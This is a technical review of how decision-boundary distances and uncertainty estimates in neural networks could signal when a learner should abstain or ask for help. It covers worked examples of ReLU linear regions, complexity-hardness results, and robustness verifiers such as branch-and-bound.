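# Decision boundaries and uncertainty estimates as the basis for safe learning in neural networks

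## What a learner must know to act safely

Safe learning means learning or acting under the requirement that serious mistakes stay rare. A learner usually meets this requirement by getting help from a person in doubtful cases or by abstaining, which means giving no answer or falling back on an action already known to be safe. Either way, it needs a signal that separates the cases it can handle from those it can't. For neural networks, researchers have looked for that signal in the decision boundary, where the network's answer changes, and in estimates of how uncertain a prediction is.

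Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee on a work surface holding only mugs and ingredients. When the robot is deployed, there is a vase on the surface. Breaking the vase could be bad, good, or neutral, and the training data is consistent with all three because it never included a vase. Reexamining that data won't settle the question, so a person has to, and the robot will get the answer only if something in its own computation triggers it to ask.

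Adding vases to the training data would take care of vases, as Plaut grants, but no training set covers every object that might turn up on a kitchen counter, and the world keeps changing after training ends. There is a separate literature on learners that ask for help, and all of these learners need a signal reliable enough to act on.

### Scores, confidence and distance

Most of the research on such signals concerns classifiers. A classifier takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns one of a fixed set of classes. A neural network does this by computing a score for each class, called a logit, through layers of arithmetic, and returning the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the constants in that arithmetic, called weights, so that the correct class scores highest on labelled examples. A robot can choose among actions in the same way, with each action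 treated as a class.

A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, so the results are positive and add up to one. The largest probability is the softmax confidence.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest class scores tie. *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) defines an input's distance to the boundary between two classes as the size of the smallest change to the input that makes their scores tie. That size depends on the norm, the rule used to measure changes, which could be Euclidean length or the largest change to any single pixel.

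A network with two classes and no intermediate layers is simple enough to compute by hand. Suppose the input is two numbers, x₁ and x₂, with weights 3 and 4 and a constant term (the bias) of −5. The score is 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, and the network outputs class A if the score is positive and class B if it is negative. The boundary is the straight line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5. The input (1, 1) scores 3 + 4 − 5 = 2, so it goes to A.

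The score falls fastest when the input moves directly against the weights, dropping by √(3² + 4²) = 5 points per unit of distance. Reducing the score from 2 to 0 therefore takes a move of 2/5 = 0.4, which is the input's distance from the line. The move ends at (0.76, 0.68). If distance is instead measured by the largest change to either coordinate, it is 2/7, about 0.29, so a distance is hard to interpret unless the norm is stated. Applying softmax to the score of 2 and a score of 0 for class B gives a confidence of e²/(e² + 1), about 0.88.

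| Input | Score | Distance to boundary | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.76, 0.68) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.4 | 0.88 |
| (2, 1) | 5 | 1 | 0.993 |
| (10, 10) | 65 | 13 | 1, to 27 decimal places |

Since the size of the score is always five times the distance from the line, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−5 × distance)). Confidence and distance are therefore equivalent signals in a two-class linear model. Here, a rule that holds back below a confidence of 0.88 picks out the same inputs as one that holds back within 0.4 of the line.

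The 5 in that formula is specific to this model. Multiplying the weights and the bias by ten doesn't move the boundary, so (1, 1) is still 0.4 away from it, but the confidence at that point rises to 0.999999998. Distance can therefore rank inputs, but it doesn't measure how often the answers at a given distance are right. The last row of the table is also a bit worrying. The model is almost certain about (10, 10) because the point is so far from the line, even though it may resemble nothing in the training data.

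### Where the two signals part

In a deep network, the same score gap can correspond to different distances from the decision boundary at different inputs. Elsayed and colleagues give the general form of the calculation above, which divides the gap between two scores by the size of the gap's gradient, or how fast the gap changes as the input moves. The result is exact for a linear model but approximate for a deep network, where the gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of the input. Suppose a two-class network gives two photographs the same score gap of 2, and the gap shrinks by 5 per unit of movement near the first photograph and by 50 near the second. The boundary is then roughly 0.4 units from the first and 0.04 from the second, but the softmax probability of the predicted class is 0.88 for both.

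In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) call a network margin-consistent if sorting inputs by score gap gives the same order as sorting them by distance to the decision boundary. Only then can the score gap, which can be read directly from any network's outputs, reliably identify inputs that lie too close to the boundary. They point out that even limiting how fast the network's outputs can change doesn't guarantee this property.

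A classifier can be very confident about an input that lies close to its decision boundary. In a well-known example, retold in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), an image classifier labelled a photograph "panda" with 57% confidence, then "gibbon" with 99% confidence after researchers made a tiny change to the pixels. The altered picture is very close to the boundary despite the classifier's near-total confidence. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that the problem with (10, 10) also occurs in ReLU networks, a common type whose units output the larger of zero and their input.

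### What a stated confidence is worth

A model's stated confidence is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the model is right. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) gives the example of a classifier that examines retinal scans. If the classifier is calibrated, about eight of every ten scans that it rates 80% likely to show disease do show it. These probabilities help a doctor, who would treat a patient with a 30% chance of disease quite differently from one with a 0.1% chance, even though both are "probably healthy".

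Calibration only requires a model's probabilities to be right on average, so a calibrated model may still be unable to tell one case from another. If half of all scans show disease, a program that answers "50%" for every scan is perfectly calibrated but useless for diagnosis. To act safely, a learner needs probabilities that are calibrated and that also differ between the cases it gets right and the cases it gets wrong.

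Softmax confidence has another limitation, which Rudner and Toner illustrate with a program that reads handwritten zip codes. If the program is shown a squashed bug, it must still divide a total probability of one among the ten digits, with no option for "none of the above". Adding that option doesn't help much, because nobody has training data that represent everything that isn't a digit.

The bug and the vase are both cases of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use. Rudner and Toner give the example of a self-driving car trained on the roads of San Francisco and then driven in a Boston winter. Engineers can prepare for snow if they expect it. Unforeseen shifts are harder to handle, and a model that is well calibrated in the laboratory is not guaranteed to stay well calibrated when they occur.

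### Three boundaries

So far "the boundary" has meant the one the network learned. The intended boundary is the one the designers would draw if they could label every possible input. Compatible boundaries are those that fit the training data as well as the learned one does.

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) retells a much-repeated story in which the US Army built a neural network to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did so well on so little data that the researchers grew suspicious. They found that the Soviet tanks had all been photographed in sunshine and the American ones under cloud, and that the network was sorting the pictures by brightness. The intended boundary, between types of tank, and the learned boundary, between levels of brightness, divided the training photographs in the same way, so the network's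 accuracy on those photographs could not show which boundary it had learned.

The tank story probably never happened, so it works as a thought experiment but shouldn't count as evidence. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, which collects decades of retellings, finds that they contradict one another on nearly everything. In some versions the tanks were photographed in sun and in others under cloud, and in some the clue is the time of day or how the film was developed. The story likely began with a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a meeting in the 1960s. In an email quoted in the forum post *machine learning and unintended consequences*, Fredkin recalls suggesting, after a talk on tank detection, that the net had merely picked up on the weather. Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall did run a real tank project at the time, but neither their 1964 paper nor Kanal's later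 recollections mention any such failure.

As a thought experiment, the tank story shows a problem with relying on distance from the learned boundary. A network that has learned to tell Soviet tanks from American ones by the brightness of the photograph would label an American tank in blazing sunshine as Soviet. Because the photograph is so bright, it lies far from the boundary, and the network's confidence is likely to be high. A learner that asks for help only near its own boundary would send its operators photographs taken in middling light and miss the one it had misclassified.

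Taylor and colleagues want a classifier that can detect, from the training set alone, that the set contains no Soviet tanks on cloudy days, and then request clarification. They call the problem inductive ambiguity identification, which means detecting inputs whose labels the training data don't determine. The MIRI talk illustrates it with eight points on a plane, four positive and four negative, that several different curves separate without error. A ninth point falls on the positive side of some curves and the negative side of others, so the eight labels don't determine the ninth, whichever curve the learner picked.

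Only plausible curves should count as compatible with the data. If any curve is allowed, then for every new point some contorted curve fits the old data and gives the opposite answer, so the learner would have to ask about everything. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, offer a practical way to narrow the set, which is to count only the predictors that a given training procedure could return. They call a procedure underspecified if many of those predictors do equally well on held-out data from the same source. Which one the procedure returns can then depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights.

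They also distinguish this from a failure in which the wrong boundary fits the data better than the right one. A network for diagnosing skin cancer came to rely on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink reflected the doctors' judgement, which may have drawn on information that isn't in the image, so a network that ignored it would have scored worse in training. Because the data favour the wrong boundary, a learner that asks only when two boundaries fit equally well would not ask in this case.

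### Chance and ignorance

The other candidate signal, uncertainty, also comes in more than one kind. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) explains the standard division with two questions: will this coin land heads or tails, and does the Swahili word "kichwa" mean head or tail? A person who speaks no Swahili might give even odds on both, but a dictionary would settle only the second. Uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from randomness in the data. Uncertainty about the word is epistemic, meaning that it comes from limited knowledge of the right model.

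They concede that the difference may not matter if the learner has to answer regardless. But it matters a great deal when the learner can refuse, wait or ask, because a question is worth asking a human only when the human knows something the learner doesn't.

More data of the same kind can't always remove epistemic uncertainty, although the usual definition says that more data can remove it and can't remove aleatoric uncertainty. Young (2026) proves this in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, with a construction that also applies to the robot in the kitchen. Suppose every training run takes place at a bare table, and the vase is equally likely to matter or not. The runs carry no information about whether it matters, so the robot's uncertainty is still one bit after a million of them. A single answer about a single vase would remove that uncertainty, which shows that it comes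 from ignorance and not chance. Young calls such uncertainty "mechanism-reducible" because only a change in where the data come from can reduce it. If vases do appear in a small fraction of the runs, the number of runs the robot needs is inversely proportional to that fraction.

The term "aleatoric" is just as relative. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that two classes can overlap when the learner sees one measurement of each object but separate cleanly when it also sees a second. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) concludes more generally that uncertainty is reducible only with respect to a stated resource. For a learner that can ask questions, the relevant resource is an answer, so the textbook phrase "more data" must include kinds of data that training never supplied.

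### Two proposals and their terms

One proposal is to estimate how uncertain each prediction is and hold back when the estimate is high. The other is to compute the decision boundary and hold back when an input lies close to it. *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2026) draws a closely related contrast between how much uncertainty there is and how much there could be before the prediction changed. The paper perturbs the model rather than the input, but the logic is similar. Under distribution shift, nobody can measure how far the new inputs depart from the old without labelled examples of the new ones, but one can still work out how much departure a prediction would survive. That limit is useful even when the actual shift has not been measured, though somebody still needs a rough idea of how large the shift is.

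An uncertainty estimate must be high where the network is likely to be wrong and low elsewhere, including on inputs unlike the training data, where it is most needed and hardest to check. It must distinguish ignorance from chance, or the learner will keep asking people about outcomes that are simply random. It must also take the right alternatives into account. Taylor and colleagues note that a classifier can become unsure about a sunny American tank only if it represents the possibility that lighting is irrelevant. Finally, the estimate must be practical to compute. Training ten copies of a network to see whether they agree is manageable for a small image classifier but much more demanding for a large language model.

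A computed boundary would have to supply the distance from each input that arrives in use to the boundary, or at least a lower bound on it. The norm used to measure that distance has to reflect changes that matter. Brightening a whole photograph, for example, is a large change in Euclidean distance but leaves the tank in it unchanged. No change smaller than the distance to the boundary can flip the network's answer, which is valuable against small disturbances, but a wrong answer can be as stable as a right one. The distance can be informative about mistakes only if the learned boundary runs close to the intended one, and no computation on the network's weights alone can establish that. Even computing the exact distance is intractable for deep networks, as Elsayed and colleagues note.

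## Computing a network's whole decision boundary

A program can in principle compute the entire decision boundary of a ReLU network exactly. Each hidden unit (a unit between the inputs and the class scores) outputs a weighted sum of what it receives plus a constant, or zero if that total is negative. The boundary is therefore made of flat pieces. A learner with a list of these pieces could work out how far any input lies from the nearest one, but the length of the list makes this difficult.

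### Flat pieces

A hidden unit is on when its weighted sum is positive and off otherwise. For a fixed pattern of on and off units, each class score is a weighted sum of weighted sums, which simplifies to one linear formula. The inputs that produce the same pattern form a linear region.

Each unit adds one linear inequality to the description of the region, depending on whether its sum is above or below zero. Together the inequalities define a convex shape, which has no dents or holes but may extend to infinity. Inside the region, the difference between two class scores is also linear, so the inputs where the scores are equal lie on a hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three). A hyperplane either misses a convex region or cuts it in a single flat piece. A two-class network therefore has at most one piece of boundary per linear region, except in the rare case where the scores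 are equal throughout a region.

With more than two classes, the decision boundary can include ties between any two of them. Tseran and Montúfar (2021), in *On the Expected Complexity of Maxout Networks*, show that the number of pieces in the boundary is at most the number of regions times the number of pairs of classes (45 pairs for ten classes).

Adding layers complicates the shape of the regions. A unit in the first hidden layer switches on and off along a straight line through the input space. A unit in the second layer receives the first layer's outputs, and the formula for those outputs changes from region to region, so the second-layer unit's switching line bends wherever it crosses a first-layer line. Gaines and Bi (2026) point out in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* that such a "bent hyperplane" can cross itself or split into separate parts.

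### An example by hand

For example, a network with two inputs and two hidden units might compute the score f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 1. It outputs class A if the score is positive and class B if the score is negative. One unit switches at x₁ = 0 and the other at x₂ = 0, so the linear regions are the four quadrants of the plane.

| Units on | Region | Score | Piece of boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
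| Both | x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0 | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | Segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1) |
| First only | x₁ > 0, x₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ − 1 | Ray down from (1, 0) |
| Second only | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ > 0 | x₂ − 1 | Ray left from (0, 1) |
| Neither | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≤ 0 | −1 | None |

The three pieces join end to end into one bent line, with class B below and to the left of it. The origin's distance from the boundary is the smallest of its distances to the three pieces. The line x₁ + x₂ = 1 comes closest to the origin at (0.5, 0.5), which lies in the quadrant where that formula holds, at a distance of 1/√2, or about 0.707. The closest points on the two rays are their ends, (1, 0) and (0, 1), both at distance 1. The origin is therefore about 0.707 from the boundary.

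The full list of pieces also gives the correct distance to the boundary where the shortcut of dividing the score gap by its gradient fails. At (−1, −1), both units are off, so the score is a constant −1 and its gradient is zero. The shortcut therefore puts the boundary infinitely far away. The true distance is 2, because the nearest boundary points are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), each on one of the rays.

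### The same thing by program

Tseran and Montúfar turn this into an algorithm for maxout networks, whose units output the largest of several linear formulas, and describe the small change that adapts it to ReLU units. The algorithm relies on linear programming, which can find a point that satisfies a list of linear inequalities or show that no such point exists.

The program starts with a single region, a box containing the inputs of interest, and goes through the network unit by unit. For each unit, it makes two copies of every region on its list, adds the inequality "this unit is on" to one and "this unit is off" to the other, and uses linear programming to discard any copy that contains no points. After each layer, it updates each region's formula for computing that layer's outputs from the original inputs, so that the next layer's inequalities can also be written in terms of those inputs.

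The list of regions is complete once the program has processed the last hidden layer. For each region and each pair of classes, the program then adds an equation that sets the two scores equal and inequalities that keep every other class from scoring higher, and tests again for a solution. If there are solutions, they form a piece of the boundary. In the hand example, the first unit cuts the box in half and the second cuts both halves, giving four regions. Three pass the final test, and the fourth fails because a tie there would require −1 = 0.

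Each test is quick. For ReLU networks, Tseran and Montúfar estimate the total running time as the number of regions, times the square of the number of units, times the cube of the number of inputs. For an image of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, the cube is about 480 million, which is large but fixed. The main difficulty is the number of regions, which can become unmanageably large.

The crudest way to build the list is to try all 2^n on/off patterns, where n is the number of units. *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections* (2025) describes this as the brute-force method. Gaines and Bi instead move from one region to the next. Their program starts from any input, writes down the inequalities that define its region, and loosens each one in turn to see whether it is a wall of the region or redundant. Flipping the unit behind a wall gives the region on the other side, and the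 program repeats this until it finds no new regions.

Gaines and Bi also prove that a region has on average at most twice as many neighbours as the network has inputs, however wide or deep the network is. In their largest complete maps, which have about five million regions each, they estimate that the two regions furthest apart are only about 71 crossings from each other. The local geometry is therefore fairly simple, but the number of regions is enormous.

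The number of regions sets only an upper limit on the number of boundary pieces. Piwek, Klukowski and Hu (2023), in *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers*, count the pieces exactly by writing the network as the difference of two convex functions. In an example with two inputs and 300 training points per class, ordinary training produced a boundary of 491 pieces. Adversarial training, which trains the network on inputs altered to provoke mistakes, produced one of 254 pieces and raised test accuracy from 99.65% to 100%. Both counts are large for a problem with only two inputs. During training, the number of boundary pieces bore little relation to the total number of regions.

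### How many regions there are

A network with one hidden layer of N units and d inputs has exactly 1 + N + C(N, 2) + … + C(N, d) regions for almost any choice of weights, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k units out of N. For 16 units and 4 inputs the formula gives 2,517, and Gaines and Bi's program found exactly that many in every such network they trained. When there are at least as many inputs as units, the sum equals its maximum, 2ᴺ, so every on/off pattern of the units occurs somewhere in the input space. A network with one hidden layer of 100 units and a 784-pixel image as input therefore has 2¹⁰⁰ regions, about 10³⁰, although some may lie outside the range of valid pixel values.

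Adding layers can make the number of linear regions grow exponentially, even with a single input. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) describes a known construction in which 3n + 4 units produce a sawtooth with 2ⁿ teeth. With 64 units, the sawtooth has over a million teeth, and if the boundary is set at half their height, the network's answer changes about two million times along one line. A single hidden layer of 64 units can produce at most 65 regions on the same line.

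The sawtooth is fragile, however. When Hanin and Rolnick added a little random noise to its weights, most of the teeth disappeared. They also proved that, in a network with random starting weights, the average number of regions along a line grows only in proportion to the number of units. Roughly, each unit switches on or off a constant number of times along the line, wherever it is in the network. The proof covers only networks before training. When they trained networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the number of regions along a line dipped early in training and then recovered, staying close to the number of units throughout.

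This is good news only for networks with very few inputs, because it applies to a line, which has one dimension. For d inputs, Hanin and Rolnick roughly estimate the total number of regions as the number of units raised to the power d, a heuristic they don't prove. A hundred units and two inputs would give about 10,000 regions, which a laptop can list. For 128 units and 8 inputs, the estimate is 7 × 10¹⁶. Tseran and Montúfar's version divides by d!, which still leaves nearly two trillion regions.

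The estimate is no longer informative for images. With 192 hidden units and 784 inputs, it gives about 10¹⁷⁹⁰, far above the maximum of 2¹⁹² (about 6 × 10⁵⁷) possible patterns. When there are more inputs than units, the average-case argument therefore gives no reason to expect less work than trying every pattern.

Looking only at the boundary helps slightly. For two classes and random weights, Tseran and Montúfar's upper bound on the expected number of boundary pieces grows as the number of units to the power d − 1, where d is the number of inputs. With two inputs, the number of pieces should grow in direct proportion to the number of units, and their measurements agree. With 784 inputs, reducing the exponent from 784 to 783 makes no practical difference.

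### What complexity theory rules out

Complexity theory gives strong reasons to doubt that a cleverer method could avoid going through the regions one by one. Explaining those reasons requires a few definitions.

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if a program can solve every case in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes, even if finding the proof is slow. The standard example is satisfiability, where the input is a formula that combines true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", and the problem is to decide whether some setting of the variables makes the whole formula true. A program can easily check one setting, but n variables have 2ⁿ possible settings.

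A problem is NP-hard if a fast program for it would yield a fast program for every problem in NP, including satisfiability. Almost all researchers believe that no such program exists. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the counting versions of NP problems, such as how many settings of a formula's variables make it true. A problem is #P-hard if a fast program for it would yield a fast program for every problem in #P. Every #P-hard problem is also NP-hard, because knowing the number of solutions is enough to tell whether there are any.

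Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, show that counting a network's linear regions exactly is #P-hard, even with one hidden layer. For such a network, a program can still quickly tell whether there is more than one region by grouping the units that switch along the same line and checking whether their kinks cancel, as they do in ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x.

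With two hidden layers, even the yes-or-no question becomes NP-hard. The proof turns any satisfiability formula into a network. For example, the formula "(not x₁) and (x₁ or x₂)" is true only when x₁ is false and x₂ is true. If false is 0 and true is 1, the four possible settings are the corners of a square. Stargalla and colleagues build a network that starts with a small constant, here 1/3. The first layer subtracts a penalty for each part of the formula that fails and another for distance from the corners. The single unit in the second layer outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. The output is flat everywhere except for a small bump at (0, 1).

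If the formula had no solution, the network would have no bump and only a single region. A fast test for a second region would therefore be a fast test for satisfiability. For n variables and m parts, the network needs only 4n + m units in the first hidden layer and one in the second.

The same construction suggests that computing the decision boundary is no easier than counting regions. If we subtract 1/6 from the output above, the score is positive near the top of the bump and negative everywhere else. Without a bump, it is negative everywhere. Deciding whether a two-class network of this kind has any decision boundary is therefore as hard as satisfiability. Stargalla and colleagues also cite a result by Froese, Grillo and Skutella that deciding whether the score is ever positive is NP-complete (both NP-hard and in NP) even for networks with one hidden layer and no constant terms.

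Estimating the count isn't much easier. Stargalla and colleagues prove that, for networks with n inputs and three or more hidden layers, it is NP-hard to guarantee an estimate within a factor of 2ⁿ of the true count. For two hidden layers they rule out a somewhat smaller but still enormous factor, and for one hidden layer the question is open.

Some of these results depend on what counts as a region, and Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions in use. Suppose the score in the hand example feeds into one more ReLU unit. The three units now have seven on/off patterns, but the output is zero in four of them, and those regions join up, so the function has only four linear regions. The hardness results for two or more layers apply to regions defined by the function. If a region is defined by its on/off pattern, it is trivial to tell whether there is more than one, though counting them exactly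 is still #P-hard.

These results concern the worst case. Assuming the usual conjectures, no fast method works for every network, and the proofs rely on networks built to encode hard puzzles. Networks trained on real data may well be easier, and Stargalla and colleagues suggest looking for faster algorithms for them. But any method that lists the regions takes at least as long as writing out the list, and on the evidence so far, the lists for trained networks are far too long even if the underlying problem is easy.

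### What is still feasible

The largest complete enumeration of a network's activation regions published by 2026 appears to be by Drammis, Berwick and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Algorithms for Exact Enumeration of Deep Neural Network Activation Regions*. They trained small networks to recognise 15 classes of handwritten characters, then gave each possible on/off pattern of the first layer to one of 99 parallel workers, which worked out how the second layer divided the region with that pattern. The largest networks had over a hundred million regions.

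| Work | Inputs | Hidden units | Regions found | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaines and Bi | 4 | 4 layers of 16 | 624,000 on average | Yes |
| Gaines and Bi | 5 | 4 layers of 16 | 5 million on average | Yes |
| Gaines and Bi | 8 | 128 | 8 million | No, search stopped |
| Gaines and Bi | 10 | 128 | 8 million | No, search stopped |
| Drammis and colleagues | Up to 784 | 2 layers of 15 | Over 100 million | Yes |

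The record-holding networks have 30 hidden units, which allow about 1.07 billion on/off patterns. Roughly a tenth or more of these patterns occurred, which fits the pessimistic expectation for high-dimensional inputs. For one of these networks, the 32,768 first-layer patterns took 43 seconds each on average, or around four hours with all 99 workers busy. That is manageable, but Drammis and colleagues found that adding two units to each layer multiplied both the number of regions and the running time by about ten. If that rate held, two layers of 64 units each would have more than 10³² regions.

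The network in the row with 10 inputs classified colour photographs, but Gaines and Bi mapped only its last two hidden layers, treating ten numbers computed by the earlier layers as the input. Distances are therefore measured in those ten numbers rather than in pixels, and a small change to the pixels might change the ten numbers a lot.

For larger networks, one option is to map the boundary on a two-dimensional slice of the input space. Tseran and Montúfar take the plane through three training images and add a linear layer in front of the network that converts positions on the plane into full images. This gives a network with two inputs, which their algorithm can handle. Slices are useful for visualizing the boundary but are a poor basis for safety decisions, because the nearest boundary point usually lies off the slice. In the hand example, the boundary is at distance 1 from the origin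 along the x₁ axis, but its nearest point is only 0.707 away. The distance measured within a slice is never less than the true distance, so relying on it can make an input seem safer than it is.

Another option is to keep all the inputs but restrict their range. *AffineLens* (Wei, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists every region inside a bounded domain that the user chooses. It handles common components such as convolutional layers (which apply the same small filter across an image) and residual connections (which let a signal skip layers). A smaller domain generally contains fewer regions, so a full list is possible within a small domain even for networks much too large to map as a whole. The list does not cover inputs outside that domain.

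Another approach is to sample inputs and record the regions they fall in. *Fast and Exact Enumeration of Deep Networks Partitions Regions* (2024) compares sampling with exact enumeration for single layers, given the same running time, and finds that sampling is good enough when the layer has few inputs. A cautious learner most needs to know about the small regions crowded around the decision boundary, but Wei and colleagues warn that samples can systematically miss small regions, especially those near the boundary.

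All of these methods require piecewise linear units. A network with smooth activation functions generally has no linear regions to list, and Gaines and Bi say their results have no immediate implications for such networks.

### Using a complete map

Suppose a learner had the full list for a network with a hundred million regions and 784 inputs. Each region's score formula takes 785 numbers, so storing all the formulas would take about 314 gigabytes at four bytes a number. Storing only the on/off patterns would take less than half a gigabyte, but the learner would have to recompute each formula when it was needed.

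The learner would still have to find the nearest piece of boundary for every new input. That means solving a small optimisation problem for each piece, as with the segment and the two rays in the hand example. If there were a hundred million pieces and each took a millisecond, a single input would take more than a day, which is too slow for a robot reaching for a mug. A program could save time by skipping the regions that are too far away to matter, but then it would not need the complete list, because it could start at the input and examine only the regions nearby.

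## Proving how far one input lies from the boundary

To decide whether to act on one input, a learner needs only that input's distance to the boundary, or a guarantee that the distance is above some safe minimum. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, call a classifier locally robust at an input if no change to that input up to a chosen size ε alters the classifier's answer.

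Checking local robustness means deciding whether any input within a distance ε of the current one gets a different answer. A program that could do this for any ε could also find the distance to the boundary by repeated halving. If the answer can change within 1 but not within 0.5, the program tries 0.75 next, and ten such steps narrow the range about a thousandfold. Computing the distance is therefore about as hard as checking local robustness for a fixed ε.

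### A puzzle around a single input

That decision is still hard, because the trick of turning a logical formula into a ReLU network also works in the space around a single input. For the formula "(not x₁) and (x₁ or x₂)", on the square where both inputs lie between 0 and 1, a small network can compute the score

s = 0.5 − x₁ − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) − m(x₁) − m(x₂).

The x₁ and ReLU terms are the penalties for the two parts of the formula. The function m(x) is the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1, and two ReLU units can compute it as ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1).

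At the corner (0, 1) both parts of the formula hold, so the penalties vanish and the score is 0.5. At each of the other three corners one part fails and the score is −0.5. At the centre of the square, (0.5, 0.5), the score is −1. If the norm is the largest change to either input, the square contains exactly the points within 0.5 of the centre. If the formula were unsatisfiable, the score would be negative across the whole square, so the network's answer at the centre can change within 0.5 only if the formula has a solution. This formula has one, and the boundary is 1/3 away from the centre, at (1/6, 5/6).

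Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking linear properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Marro and Lombardi extended the proof to the special case of deciding whether a nearby input gets a different answer. The problem is in NP because anyone who has such an input can check it by running the network once.

Proving that no such input exists is coNP-complete. For a problem in coNP, a program can quickly check evidence that the answer is no, but there may be no short proof that the answer is yes. One altered photograph is enough to show that an input is too close to the boundary, but a cautious learner needs a guarantee that the input is far enough away, which may require a very long proof.

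Even a rough estimate of the distance can be hard to compute. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), by Weng, Zhang and colleagues, proves this for distance measured by adding up the sizes of the changes to all the inputs. Unless every problem in NP can be solved in polynomial time, no polynomial-time program can guarantee an estimate within a factor of 0.99 × ln n of the true distance, where n is the number of units. For 10,000 units, that factor is about nine.

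These results, like those on counting regions, concern the worst case. Even networks that encode puzzles can be manageable at moderate sizes. In a 2026 competition, four programs solved all 100 problems in a set built from random logical formulas with up to 100 variables.

### Bounding a score

The programs in that competition are verifiers, which try to prove that a network has some property for every input in a given set, or to find a counterexample. For local robustness, the set contains every input within ε of the current one, and the property is that the current class has the highest score for each of them. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false claim as proved, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time.

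Many verifiers first search for a counterexample by following the gradient of the scores. If they find none, they try to prove that none exists by computing an upper bound on how much a rival class's score could exceed the current class's score over the region being checked. If the bound is below zero, the rival's score is lower than the current class's throughout that region.

For example, suppose the rival's lead is g(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) − 1.5, and the input x = 0 may change by up to 1 in either direction. The lead rises from −1.5 at x = −1 to −0.5 at x = 0 and stays there, so its true maximum is −0.5 and the answer never changes. The verifier has to prove this without plotting the function.

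The simplest method computes a lowest and a highest possible value for every unit, one layer at a time. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*, calculate the highest value of a weighted sum from the highest values of the inputs with positive weights and the lowest values of those with negative weights. Here the first unit lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so g is at most 2 − 0 − 1.5 = 0.5. This bound is above zero, so it doesn't prove that g stays negative. The bound is too high because it combines a value of 2 for the first unit with a value of 0 for the second, although the first unit reaches 2 only at x = 1, where the second equals 1.

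Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, exploit this weakness. They build image classifiers containing many pairs of ReLU units that receive the same signal plus different constants. The difference within each pair can never be negative, but a verifier that bounds the two units separately may compute a negative lower bound for it. The networks are robust by construction, so any failure to prove robustness comes from the verifier's loose bounds.

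Linear bounds are tighter because they keep track of how each unit depends on x. On the interval from −1 to 1 the first unit is never off, so it equals x + 1 exactly. The second can be on or off, which makes it "unstable" in the field's terms. Its output is never below the line αx, for any slope α between 0 and 1. Substituting that line gives

g(x) ≤ (x + 1) − αx − 1.5 = (1 − α)x − 0.5.

A slope of 0 still gives a bound of 0.5, at x = 1, but a slope of 1 gives −0.5 everywhere, which completes the proof. The α in α,β-CROWN, the best-known verifier, refers to slopes like this one, which the program tunes for each unstable unit.

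The other way to finish the proof is to split the problem at x = 0. To the left, the second unit is off, so g(x) = x − 0.5, which is at most −0.5. To the right, both units are on and g is exactly −0.5. Interval bounds would still fail on the right half, where they again give an upper bound of 2 − 0 − 1.5 = 0.5.

Splitting becomes necessary if the allowed change doubles to 2. The first unit is then unstable too, and its tightest linear upper bound is 0.75x + 1.5. The bound on g becomes (0.75 − α)x, which the best slope, α = 0.75, lowers only to 0. Splitting once at x = 0 lowers the bound to −0.5.

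| Method | Upper bound on g, change up to 1 | Upper bound on g, change up to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Linear bounds, slope 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Linear bounds, best slope | −0.5 | 0 |
| Linear bounds after one split | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| True maximum | −0.5 | −0.5 |

This repeated splitting is called branch and bound. Whenever the bounds fail to settle a case, the verifier picks an unstable unit, treats "on" and "off" as separate cases and computes new bounds for each. Once every unit in a case is fixed, the network is linear there and the bound is exact, so the method is complete for ReLU networks. In the worst case, the verifier has to check every on/off pattern of the unstable units, but the bounds often settle a case early, so the verifier can skip splitting it further.

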